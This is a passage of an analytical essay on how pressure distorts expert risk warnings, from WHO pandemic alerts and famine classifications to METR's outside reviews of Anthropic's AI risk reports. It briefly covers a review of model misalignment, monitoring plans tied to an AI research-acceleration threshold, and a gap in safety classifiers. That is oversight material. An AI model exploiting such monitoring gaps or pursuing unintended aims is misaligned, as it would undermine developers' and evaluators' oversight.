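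- Five emergency committee members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO judged none serious enough to exclude anyone, but it published them only in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over.
- The phase structure was "needlessly complex", with more stages than there were different responses. A scale built by matching each threshold to an action would have avoided this.

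John Mackenzie, who chaired the emergency committee, told the reviewers that anonymity was essential because drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and governments would otherwise put members under enormous pressure. The reviewers disagreed and concluded that WHO should have named the members from the start. The events of May 2009 support the reviewers, because anonymity did not stop the pressure that evidently mattered, which states put on Chan openly at WHO's assembly. Mackenzie recalled that several had made "quite an impassioned plea" against phase 6.

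The independence of Fineberg's committee was also open to question, because Chan had appointed it. Critics complained that many members were trusted WHO advisers or government employees, according to Medical Xpress (2010). CIDRAP News' *WHO pandemic review wraps up second meeting* reports that two members withdrew over their links to WHO's pandemic response. But the committee had unrestricted access to WHO's internal documents, took testimony in sessions open to the press, and published findings that embarrassed the agency. Its conclusion about commercial influence is credible with respect to attempts to buy a decision. Years of consulting fees might still have shaped how some experts thought about antiviral drugs, and documents and interviews would be unlikely to reveal that.

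### Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020

WHO can also issue a legal alert, called a "public health emergency of international concern". Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, the director-general decides whether to declare one after hearing from an emergency committee. Until 2025 this alert had only one level.

On 4 June 2014, with Ebola spreading in West Africa, senior WHO staff in Africa raised the idea of declaring an emergency. Sylvie Briand, a senior official at headquarters, called it a "last resort". Six days later, a memo to Director-General Margaret Chan warned that the affected countries could see a declaration, or even a committee meeting to discuss one, as a "hostile act". The Associated Press obtained these documents. According to CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, staff also worried about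 the countries' economies and the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, after nearly 1,000 people had died. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had activated its own emergency centre on 9 July.

WHO denied that politics had played a role, according to CTV News. In internal talking points, it argued that people crossed the region's borders so freely that a declaration made no sense until the virus threatened other countries, which happened in July when a sick traveller reached Nigeria. Christopher Stokes, general director of Doctors Without Borders, found it strange to deny that an epidemic in three countries was international.

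The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), an outside body, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in WHO's warning about Ebola. It gave several causes, including unreliable data, poor communication inside WHO and initial denial by some national authorities. It also listed worry about challenging governments, and the criticism WHO had received for declaring an emergency over H1N1. The attacks on the H1N1 warning had therefore helped to delay the Ebola warning, even though Fineberg's committee had rejected the most serious of them.

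There was reason to worry about the countries' economies. More than 40 countries imposed travel or trade restrictions that WHO had not recommended, which hurt the places that most needed help and made it harder for health workers and supplies to reach them. A country that expects this treatment has a reason to hide its next outbreak. The panel suggested insurance that would pay a country when WHO found a serious risk there, so that reporting an outbreak would cost it less. It also wanted an intermediate alert level below a full emergency.

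The 2014 memo also showed that a director-general who doesn't want to hear the experts' answer can put off asking them. Mackenzie had told Fineberg's reviewers that the emergency committee "did not exist outside meetings" and could give its views only when asked. A fixed trigger, such as confirmed spread in a third country, could convene the committee automatically, so no official would have to take the blame for calling the meeting.

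There is less evidence of political pressure over COVID-19. The committee first met on 22 January 2020, and Pielke, in *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*, quotes its record of "divergent views". It advised against declaring an emergency that day and again the next. On 30 January it changed its advice, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, declared an emergency the same day. Experts can disagree about a new virus for a week without political pressure. WHO first used the word "pandemic" on 11 March, according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*.

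According to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of COVID-19, called the alert system "too slow—and too meek". It also proposed that the WHO director-general serve a single seven-year term instead of a renewable five-year one, so that no director-general would need governments' votes to stay in office. But many governments did little even after WHO declared an emergency, and the panel called February 2020 "a lost month" (Nebehay, 2021, *WHO Panel Recommendations To Stop the Next Pandemic*). Declaring the emergency eight days earlier would have achieved little if governments had wasted those days too.

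In June 2024 WHO's members added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", to the regulations, and it came into force in September 2025. It applies to an infectious disease that already qualifies as an international emergency and requires rapid, coordinated international action. The disease must also be spreading widely across countries, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social and economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. According to Think Global Health, the new level was meant to be a stronger alarm than the existing one. This may help with governments that ignored the 2020 declaration, but the Ebola panel had asked for a level below the emergency, so that a director-general could warn the world earlier and with less diplomatic friction. The new level also gives a reluctant government an excuse to wait, since an ordinary emergency is no longer the highest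 alarm.

### Famine and the people who control access

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a five-phase scale for hunger, run by a partnership of UN agencies and aid organisations. The highest phase for an area is famine, which has three numerical criteria:

- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, judged by their weight for their height.
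- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

War often makes it impossible to measure one of the three criteria for famine. In such cases, IPC analysts may classify "famine with reasonable evidence" if there is clear evidence that two criteria have been met and they judge from the other evidence that the third probably has been too. National working groups, in which governments usually take part, do most of the analysis by consensus. A small Famine Review Committee of independent experts checks the finding before the IPC announces a famine.

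The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) uses the same scale but publishes its own analyses. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) created it in the 1980s and funded it. The review committee can also reject a finding as too alarming. In June 2024 it declined to endorse a FEWS NET analysis pointing to famine in northern Gaza, because the evidence was too uncertain.

On 23 December 2024 FEWS NET published another alert about the area. *Famine (IPC Phase 5) Will Likely Occur in North Gaza* (2024) described a famine scenario unfolding under a "near-total blockade" of food. The next day Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, called the data "outdated and inaccurate", and the Israeli government praised him for it, according to JNS's *US envoy to Israel slams Washington-funded report alleging famine in Gaza* (2024). FEWS NET withdrew the alert within days. In a note on its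 website, it said the alert was under review and promised a new version in January, according to Al Jazeera's *Retraction Of Us Backed Gaza Famine Report Draws Anger Scrutiny* (2024).

USAID confirmed that it had asked for the withdrawal (Knickmeyer, 2024, *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning*). The agency said it had read the report before publication, pointed out discrepancies in the population estimates and asked FEWS NET to explain how they affected the forecast. USAID also said that it had raised these concerns before Lew spoke, and that FEWS NET published without resolving them.

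The dispute was mainly about how many of the 65,000 to 75,000 people thought to remain in the area had since fled. FEWS NET forecast between two and 15 hunger-related deaths a day at some point between January and March, and said its assessment would hold even if only 10,000 people were left. That range matches the famine rate of two deaths per 10,000 people a day, which gives two deaths a day in a population of 10,000 and 15 in one of 75,000. Uncertainty about the population therefore changed the expected number of deaths, but not necessarily the classification.

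USAID's objection still had some merit, because the same few trucks would provide seven times as much food per person for 10,000 people as for 70,000. A paragraph about this would have improved the alert. But a funder can ask for one, or publish its own criticism, without having the warning taken down. FEWS NET could also have published USAID's objections beside the alert and let readers judge both. Scott Paul of the aid group Oxfam America took no position on the data but objected that Lew had used his political power to undermine an expert agency.

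Relying on a single funder is dangerous even when the funder and the warning body have no dispute. In January 2025 the new Trump administration froze most foreign aid, and FEWS NET went offline for months. The freeze covered far more than famine monitoring and had no known connection with the Gaza alert, but it stopped warnings about every country that FEWS NET covered.

Governments can also stop cooperating. In June 2021 an IPC analysis found about 350,000 people in catastrophic hunger in and around Tigray, a region of Ethiopia at war with the federal government. The Ethiopian government did not endorse the analysis, and regular analyses of the region stopped. Sudan suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, a day before the Famine Review Committee published a report that famine had spread to five areas. The committee doesn't need the consent of the government concerned to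 publish, but a government at war can keep out the surveyors who collect the data the committee needs.

On 22 August 2025 the IPC announced a famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. Israel rejected the finding and demanded a retraction. Its government said the IPC had relied on partial data from Hamas and had lowered the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15%. The IPC replied that its rules already contained both thresholds, for different measurements. The 30% threshold applies to weight for height, and the 15% threshold applies to the circumference of a child's upper arm, which is quicker to measure in a war zone.

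Israel's objection about deaths is harder to answer. About a million people were in the governorate, so the famine threshold implied roughly 200 hunger-related deaths a day, and the recorded number was far lower. The committee judged that the real rate had probably passed the threshold, because the systems for counting deaths had largely collapsed and records often omit malnourished people who die of infections at home. It followed the rule for missing evidence as written. Still, the classification on this criterion rested on expert judgement that nobody could check against a count.

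The written criteria helped the IPC withstand the pressure, because its critics had to say which threshold or data they thought was wrong. The rule for missing evidence matters even more where one side controls access. If a famine finding required all three measurements, a government could block the finding by keeping surveyors from counting deaths. In December 2025, after a ceasefire had let in more food, the IPC reported that no area of Gaza was then in famine. Lowering a classification when conditions improve makes it easier to trust the agency when it raises one.

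### A volcano notice in a ski town

Mammoth Lakes is a ski resort in eastern California, beside Long Valley Caldera, a large volcanic depression. In May 1980 four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the area, and surveys later found the ground had risen about 25 centimetres. In late May 1982, just before a holiday weekend, the US Geological Survey (USGS) issued a "notice of potential volcanic hazard", the lowest of its three warning levels. The Los Angeles Times had printed the story first, so many local officials learned of the danger from the newspaper.

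No eruption followed. House prices fell and businesses closed, although a national recession and overbuilding before 1982 also contributed. Residents joked that USGS stood for "US Guessing Society". Local voters removed a county supervisor who had supported the county's plan for a second road out of town as an evacuation route, and the county named the road Mammoth Scenic Loop.

The residents had little direct power over a federal agency, and the notice stayed in force despite their anger. But in 1983 the USGS replaced its three levels with a single formal warning for serious hazards, and the Mammoth Lakes notice lapsed because its level no longer existed. The town's anger may have contributed to that decision, but it's hard to tell how much. Abolishing the lowest level also removed the USGS's formal way of telling people that a volcano was restless without predicting an eruption.

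Local costs can affect an alert level even when nobody complains to the scientists. The geographer Carina Fearnley interviewed people at the five American volcano observatories between 2007 and 2009 about how they chose alert levels. Officially, the levels described what the volcano was doing, but scientists found the data hard to interpret. They also considered social and economic risks when deciding whether to change a level, including what a change would cost the people nearby.

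Scientists often live near the volcano and know what a false alarm would do to their neighbours, so it is understandable that they consider this harm when setting the alert level. But it leaves outsiders unsure whether a low level means that the volcano is quiet or that scientists wanted to avoid a false alarm. Fearnley favours more open deliberation, which seems better than pretending that the harm plays no part. Scientists could publish their estimate of the danger before discussing with local officials how to respond, so that the discussion can't change the estimate.

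### Officials who speak over the experts

On 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States, President Trump wrote that Alabama was among the states that would most likely be hit harder than anticipated. About twenty minutes later, the National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, told the public that the storm would not affect the state. Its forecasters were answering worried callers and did not know that the rumour came from the president. The storm stayed well to the east of Alabama.

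Five days later the Weather Service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issued an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham office for speaking in absolute terms. NOAA said that some earlier forecasts had given a chance of tropical-storm winds in Alabama, and maps from the preceding days did show a small chance in part of the state. But the agency's leaders had published the criticism without consulting the Birmingham forecasters, and its effect was to support the president against them.

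NOAA's scientific-integrity policy barred officials from interfering with scientific findings for political reasons. An outside panel from the National Academy of Public Administration investigated and concluded in 2020 that Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, and Julie Roberts, a senior communications official, had violated it. Jacobs kept his job. Trump later nominated him to lead the agency permanently, and the Senate confirmed him in October 2025. The forecasters got a public ruling in their favour, but the person responsible for enforcing the policy within NOAA worked under Jacobs.

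The consequences were much worse in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy that had felt months of small earthquakes by March 2009. A local technician was alarming people with predictions based on radon gas. On 31 March, Italy's Civil Protection Department brought the national commission on major risks to the city. The head of the department described the visit as a media operation to calm the public, in a phone call that investigators recorded for another case.

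Before the meeting his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy. He agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. The claim about released energy was wrong, and it was not the scientists' conclusion. At the meeting they considered a major earthquake unlikely but said they couldn't rule one out. Most of them left without speaking to the press, and the minutes became public only after the earthquake. Early on 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that some victims had stayed indoors that night because officials had reassured them, although the local custom was to go outside after a tremor.

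In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many seismologists abroad protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, although the case was mainly about how the commission had assessed and communicated the risk. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

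On appeal, most of the blame fell on the official who gave the reassurance. But the scientists let him describe their conclusions before they had reached them, and they did not correct him. On the evening of 31 March, they could have issued a short statement in their own words telling residents that the risk was low but real. A warning body therefore needs the right to publish its own account, and its members need to treat using that right as part of their job.

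### Which way the pressure pushes

| Case | Route of pressure | Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO influenza phases, 2009 | Member states asked WHO to wait | Written phases, and a later review with access to WHO's files | Phase 6 delayed; no evidence of commercial influence |
| Ebola, 2014 | WHO staff feared offending affected states | An expert committee that couldn't convene itself | Emergency declared two months after staff raised it |
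| COVID-19, 2020 | None established; the experts disagreed | The same kind of committee | Emergency declared eight days after the first meeting |
| FEWS NET in Gaza, 2024 | The funder asked for a withdrawal | None strong enough to resist the funder | Alert withdrawn |
| IPC in Sudan, 2024 | The government left the process | A review committee that doesn't need its consent | Famine finding published |
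| IPC in Gaza, 2025 | Israel disputed the data and thresholds | Numerical criteria and a rule for missing evidence | Famine finding stood |
| Mammoth Lakes, 1982 | Local anger over lost business | A federal agency independent of the town | Notice stayed, then lapsed when the agency abolished the level |
| Hurricane Dorian, 2019 | NOAA's leaders sided with the president against forecasters | A scientific-integrity policy | Ruling against two officials; the acting head stayed |
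| L'Aquila, 2009 | An official gave reassurance in the scientists' name | None in practice | The public heard that there was no danger |

In seven of these nine cases, the pressure was towards less alarm. The exception is Dorian, where the president had overstated the danger and the forecasters corrected him. The COVID-19 record does not establish that there was any pressure. These cases might suggest that pressure on expert warning bodies usually pushes the level down.

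But these are selected cases and can't show how often it happens. Inquiries tend to follow disasters and look for reasons why the warning came late or was too weak. An agency that exaggerates a danger to protect its budget may never face an inquiry, because an unnecessary warning usually causes less outrage than a missing one. Cases in which experts ignored a minister's phone call and nothing more happened are also unlikely to become public.

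It is useful to ask who gains from a change in the level. States that depend on trade and tourism, a government accused of starving civilians and a town that depends on visitors all wanted a low level. The American officials who pressed for a higher terrorism level in 2004 had more to fear from a missed attack than from a false alarm. In 2009 drug companies stood to gain if WHO declared phase 6, while many governments wanted to avoid it. There is much stronger evidence that the governments influenced WHO than that the companies tried to.

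### The same routes in AI

Developers control most of the data about their models, much as a government at war controls access to its hungry regions. An AI level-setter could borrow the IPC's rule for missing evidence. For example, a cyber level might require evidence that a model finds unknown software flaws, turns them into working attacks and does both without human help. If a developer withheld the test results for one of these, the level-setter could still raise the level based on evidence of the other two and a reasoned judgement about the third. This would cause some false alarms, but the developer could correct them and bring the level down by releasing the missing results.

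The FEWS NET case suggests that funders of AI model evaluations should be able to comment on a report before publication and have their objections printed with it, but not to delay or withdraw it. It would also be safer to have several funders pay into a common pool some years ahead than to rely on one funder that can stop paying at any time. Developers can restrict evaluators in similar ways through the terms on which they give access to their models, even when they don't fund the evaluations.

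A developer that plans to sell shares to the public has a new reason to fear a high risk level, which could reduce the price or delay the sale. Its staff and early investors may have most of their wealth in those shares, much as people in Mammoth Lakes had theirs in houses. US securities law works against this pressure by requiring companies to disclose important risks to investors, but lawyers may accept a prospectus with pages of general warnings. The body that sets risk levels could publish on fixed dates, with extra announcements only when the level changes, so that a company's bankers can't easily bargain over the timing. The body's staff should not own shares in the companies they rate.

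A high risk level can also be good publicity. A developer may welcome a finding that its model is the best in the world at hacking if the finding attracts customers and doesn't restrict sales. Evaluators and safety agencies may find it easier to raise money when the danger looks greater. AI risk levels therefore need protection against exaggeration too, and the Famine Review Committee's rejection of a FEWS NET finding in June 2024 is a good example to follow.

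Rivalry between states could push levels in both directions, because a government may want a low level for its own companies' models and a high one for a competitor's. An international body for AI risk would depend on those governments for money, appointments and access, as WHO does, and it should expect pleas like those WHO received in May 2009. It could apply the same published tests to models from every country and put its decisions to a panel whose members no single government can remove. It could also require governments to make any request to change a level in writing, and publish the request with the decision.

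## Having a risk level checked from outside

AI developers set the risk levels for their own models, so it is important that someone else can check those levels. Even competent checkers can fail, because the company under review often chooses them, pays them, decides what they see and edits what they publish. The best evidence on how much this control matters comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

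### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat makes many industrial plants hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose its own auditor and pay the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, picked at random, kept the old system. The researchers changed four things for the others:

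- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, so the plant could not reward a kind report or punish a harsh one.
- Other technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system reported 7% of plants as exceeding the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true share was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that in fact broke the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

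Many auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones can't explain the result. But the trial tested the four changes together, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, for instance. The cuts in pollution came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Accurate reports would probably have had much less effect if nobody had been ready to act on them.

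Payment can also influence judgements when nobody invents readings. Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and they once made their money by selling these grades to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its grades rose and the gap closed. Comparing the two agencies allows for changes in the economy that affected both, though the study was not a randomised trial.

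### A threshold at a factor of two

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, has reviewed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This avoids the main problem with rating agencies, which are paid by those they rate. But METR still depends on the companies for access, and donors who worry about AI may welcome an alarming result.

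AI could help build its own successors so quickly that nobody has time to check whether each one is safe. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this danger. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the threshold is reached when Anthropic's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

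Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May, in its first review of the company's case, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research a great deal before automating it fully. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research.

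Anthropic was expected to revise the report in response, and METR published a second review to cover the changes. Judging the conclusion and the evidence separately was useful, because a company that reaches the right answer by a poor method may get the next one wrong. A reviewer who gave only an overall verdict would have had to choose between endorsing a weak argument and disputing a rating they thought was correct.

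Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests. In the public version, Anthropic claimed a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa writes that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more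 informative than "less than two".

On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But it thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Both can be true, because an early-warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before the danger arrives. METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether the company's stronger precautions were already due.

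Anthropic's public statement fairly summarized the company's best guess but gave a misleading picture of what it knew. The estimate of 1.97 was below 2, and the company suspected that it was too high. But the gap is only 1.5%, far smaller than any likely error in measuring the speed of research, and the public version left out the admission that the true figure might be above 2. KSL reports that METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outside reviewer could not have discovered this without access to the private version.

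### The estimate for October

On the same day, METR published a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated the speed of progress in October, three months after the models that the Risk Report covered. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, and held about 15 interviews.

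METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also weighing its interviews and other internal data, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

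The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that other assumptions about how difficulty varies between test tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

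This estimate also measures something slightly different from the threshold. METR compared the pace in October with the pace in the past. In August, Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Hiring or a new training method could raise METR's figure without any help from AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October. The pace rose by 0.9 times its old level, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a speed-up of roughly 1.7, which is below the threshold. If the pace had really tripled, the same share would give a speed-up of 2.6, well above the threshold.

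People who knew the evidence well still disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought it probably had been. This was her own view, and METR's formal verdict on the July models was only "plausible".

Staff at Anthropic reported much larger gains. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had argued in July that each researcher's output had more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagreed. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024.

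Neither figure can be compared with the factor of 2, because a faster researcher may still have to wait for computers. Suppose a project spends half its time on work by people and half on training runs. If AI makes the people 12 times faster and the training runs take as long as before, the project takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of its original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast.

METR had access to Anthropic's newest unreleased models, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to thezvi. The results from the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Including the unreleased models made that explanation much less likely.

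### What to do when the estimate straddles the line

A threshold at "a factor of 2" is incomplete unless the developer also states how sure it has to be. METR's October figures can illustrate this if the difference between past pace and pace without AI is set aside. The central estimate is 1.9 and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. There are at least three rules that a developer could apply:

- **Best estimate.** The threshold counts as crossed when the central estimate reaches 2. On these figures it has not been crossed.
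- **Proof of crossing.** It counts as crossed only when the whole interval is above 2. If the interval keeps its proportions, its lower end is about 79% of the central estimate, so the central estimate would have to reach about 2.5.
- **Proof of safety.** It counts as crossed unless the whole interval is below 2. The upper end is about 1.47 times the central estimate, so the developer would have to act once the central estimate reached about 1.4.

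The same published number can therefore mean 1.4, 2 or 2.5 in practice. A company that doesn't set the rule in advance can choose whichever value suits it once the results come in, without misreporting any measurement.

The developer can use the cost-loss rule to choose. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the October interval implies about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Suppose better security and monitoring would cost a tenth of the loss they could be expected to prevent. They are worth having once the chance passes 10%, so the developer should act. A long pause in research might cost half the loss it would prevent, so a 40% chance would not justify it. A developer could publish a required probability for each consequence, with a low one for preparation and a higher one for stopping work.

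The rule also affects how carefully the developer measures. A developer that has to act only on proof of crossing benefits from a vague measurement, because a wide interval takes longer to rise entirely above 2. Requiring it to act unless it can prove safety rewards precision, and suits an early-warning threshold better because the first response should take little effort. But this second rule would also give the developer a reason to report too narrow an interval, so the outside reviewer should calculate the interval and include the uncertainty from the choice of method. For Anthropic's speed-up, that would mean taking the range from 1.1 to 2.9 seriously.

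An outside review also needs a deadline. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July appeared 16 weeks later. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training runs for three newer internal models between July and October. If precautions had depended on the outside review, at least two of those models would have been ready before anyone decided whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

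### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could publish a summary of the kinds of data it had seen, but not the detailed list. The redactions also limited what METR could say about its more detailed estimates of the speed-up, according to KSL.

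METR was allowed to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR still acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended them more fully on the day of publication, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying.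 He called this a trade-off and said the company was still assessing it.

The safety argument is a good reason to withhold some of the material. If a particular change in training doubled the pace of research, publishing the details would probably help every rival copy it. The argument is weaker for estimates of how fast research is going, because a rival learns much less from "1.97" than from an account of how Anthropic got there. A rival can still learn something from the estimate alone, such as which kind of research is worth more money, but the public also needs the estimate more than it needs the details.

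Keeping a secret from rivals serves both safety and profit, so outsiders can't tell which reason lay behind a particular redaction. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. McCandlish is the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who decide on its risk levels. This doesn't mean that he was insincere, but he was defending limits on the evidence against a risk level he helps set.

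Gujarat's back-checks suggest a partial solution. A second team, bound to the same secrecy, could read METR's full report, repeat a random sample of its calculations and publish a short statement on whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether each redaction fits the reason given. The team would have to come from outside METR and Anthropic, and its members would need protection from both. A public body could also do this check. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the information. A subpoena would overcome a refusal, but members of Congress are not well placed to repeat the calculations, and a document that reaches many offices is hard to keep secret.

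METR could dispute Anthropic's rating but had no power to change it. McCandlish said on 5 November that the company planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic therefore controls the decision and its timing. A firmer rule would give the developer a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to accept a reviewer's finding or publish its reasons for rejecting it. The precautions attached to the threshold would apply in the meantime.

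### Terms of a review

METR wrote two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report under very different terms, and they appeared 16 days apart. It published the first on 20 October, about the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. Anthropic made no redactions. METR changed some wording after Anthropic commented, but it did not change any of its conclusions.

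Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators on 15 October, five days before that review appeared. Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on their review before the announcement, so they did not have the new access. The table compares the terms of the three tiers with those of the two METR reviews. Its sources are Jurkovic and colleagues, METR and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

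| Review or tier | What the evaluators can see | Anthropic's power over the text | What they can tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment, 20 October | The internal Risk Report only | Veto over publication; may redact anything | METR disclosed the veto and stated that Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR on research speed, 5 November | The private Risk Report, internal data and interviews | May redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them |
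| First tier | What a narrow investigation requires | Must approve publication | Nothing without approval to publish |
| Second tier | More information than the first tier | May redact but not block | May challenge redactions in public |
| Third tier | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | May redact narrow categories but not block | May challenge redactions in public |

A developer's power to veto outside reviews can make the published record misleading. Suppose ten evaluators review a company's models and four find serious problems. If the company blocks two of the critical reviews, the public sees eight reviews, two of them critical. The share with serious problems appears to be 25% when it is really 40%, and readers can't correct for this because they don't know that the other two reviews exist. A veto can do damage even if the developer never uses it, because evaluators who expect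 one may soften their conclusions before the company asks.

A redaction does less harm if the reviewer can disclose it, because readers can then see that something is missing and trust the conclusion less. Readers can therefore learn more about the limits of the November review than they could have if it had been subject to a secret veto. Anthropic removed far more from it than from the October review, but the number of redactions is a poor way to compare the two, because Jurkovic and colleagues had read only the company's own account and so had less confidential information to reveal.

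### Evaluators inside the company

The third tier is meant to fix the problem of access. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*.

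Evaluators inside a company can find problems that don't appear in any report. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use, had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. A reviewer who sees only the company's written account can't find a gap the company has missed, but one who can examine internal systems and question the engineers might. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, but it is in the first tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

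These terms came out of difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published proposals asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any limits on access.

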